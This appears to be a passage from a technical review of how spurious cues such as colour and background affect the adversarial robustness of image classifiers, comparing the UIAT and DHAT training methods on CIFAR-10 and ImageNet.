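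A spurious cue can also help a network resist attacks. Moayeri and colleagues brightened one colour channel of CIFAR-10 images by a quarter of its range, usually red for five classes and green for the other five. Ordinary networks were more accurate under attack when colour and class were more strongly linked in their training data, provided the link also held in the test images. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as without one.

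Nasery and colleagues found that colour was a fragile cue, but some of their backgrounds were close to the dividing line between the classes. A shift of a quarter of the range is much harder to reverse with a barely visible change. An attacker who could recolour the whole image would still reverse it easily.

These experiments support a version of claim 1, because training against small pixel changes made the networks rely more on backgrounds. Such a network may resist pixel changes better but be easier to fool with a new background. However, the training did not target a specific cue. The tests also measured accuracy rather than confidence, so they do not show whether the networks became overconfident in the background.

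### Training towards high-confidence targets

Later work links background reliance to a kind of adversarial training that uses inverse adversarial examples. These are images altered to make a network more confident in the right answer. The method, called UIAT, trains a network to give attacked images outputs like those it gives these high-confidence images.

Zhang and colleagues found that this shifted the network's activity from the object towards the background. Making the inverse changes three times as large raised accuracy under AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 training images from 61.5% to 65.3%, but lowered it on test images from 52.1% to 50.9%. The more confident targets therefore made the network fit its training images better without making it more robust on new ones.

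Their own method, DHAT, estimates how much of the high-confidence output comes from the background and subtracts it:

corrected logits = logits for the whole image − logits for the background alone

The method trains the network to match the corrected logits on attacked images. A second loss term reduces the overlap between the logits for the whole image and those for the background.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
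|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, UIAT | 82.9% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DHAT | 84.0% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet, UIAT | 62.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, DHAT | 65.9% | 41.7% |

DHAT improved both accuracy and robustness, so reducing reliance on the background doesn't have to make a network easier to attack. But the evidence that backgrounds caused the problem is indirect. Zhang and colleagues mainly defined the background as the parts of an image that activated the network least, which may include parts of the object. They also measured spurious correlation by the difference in robustness between training and test images, which any kind of overfitting would increase. Replacing the backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues did, would test more directly whether DHAT makes a network rely less on them.
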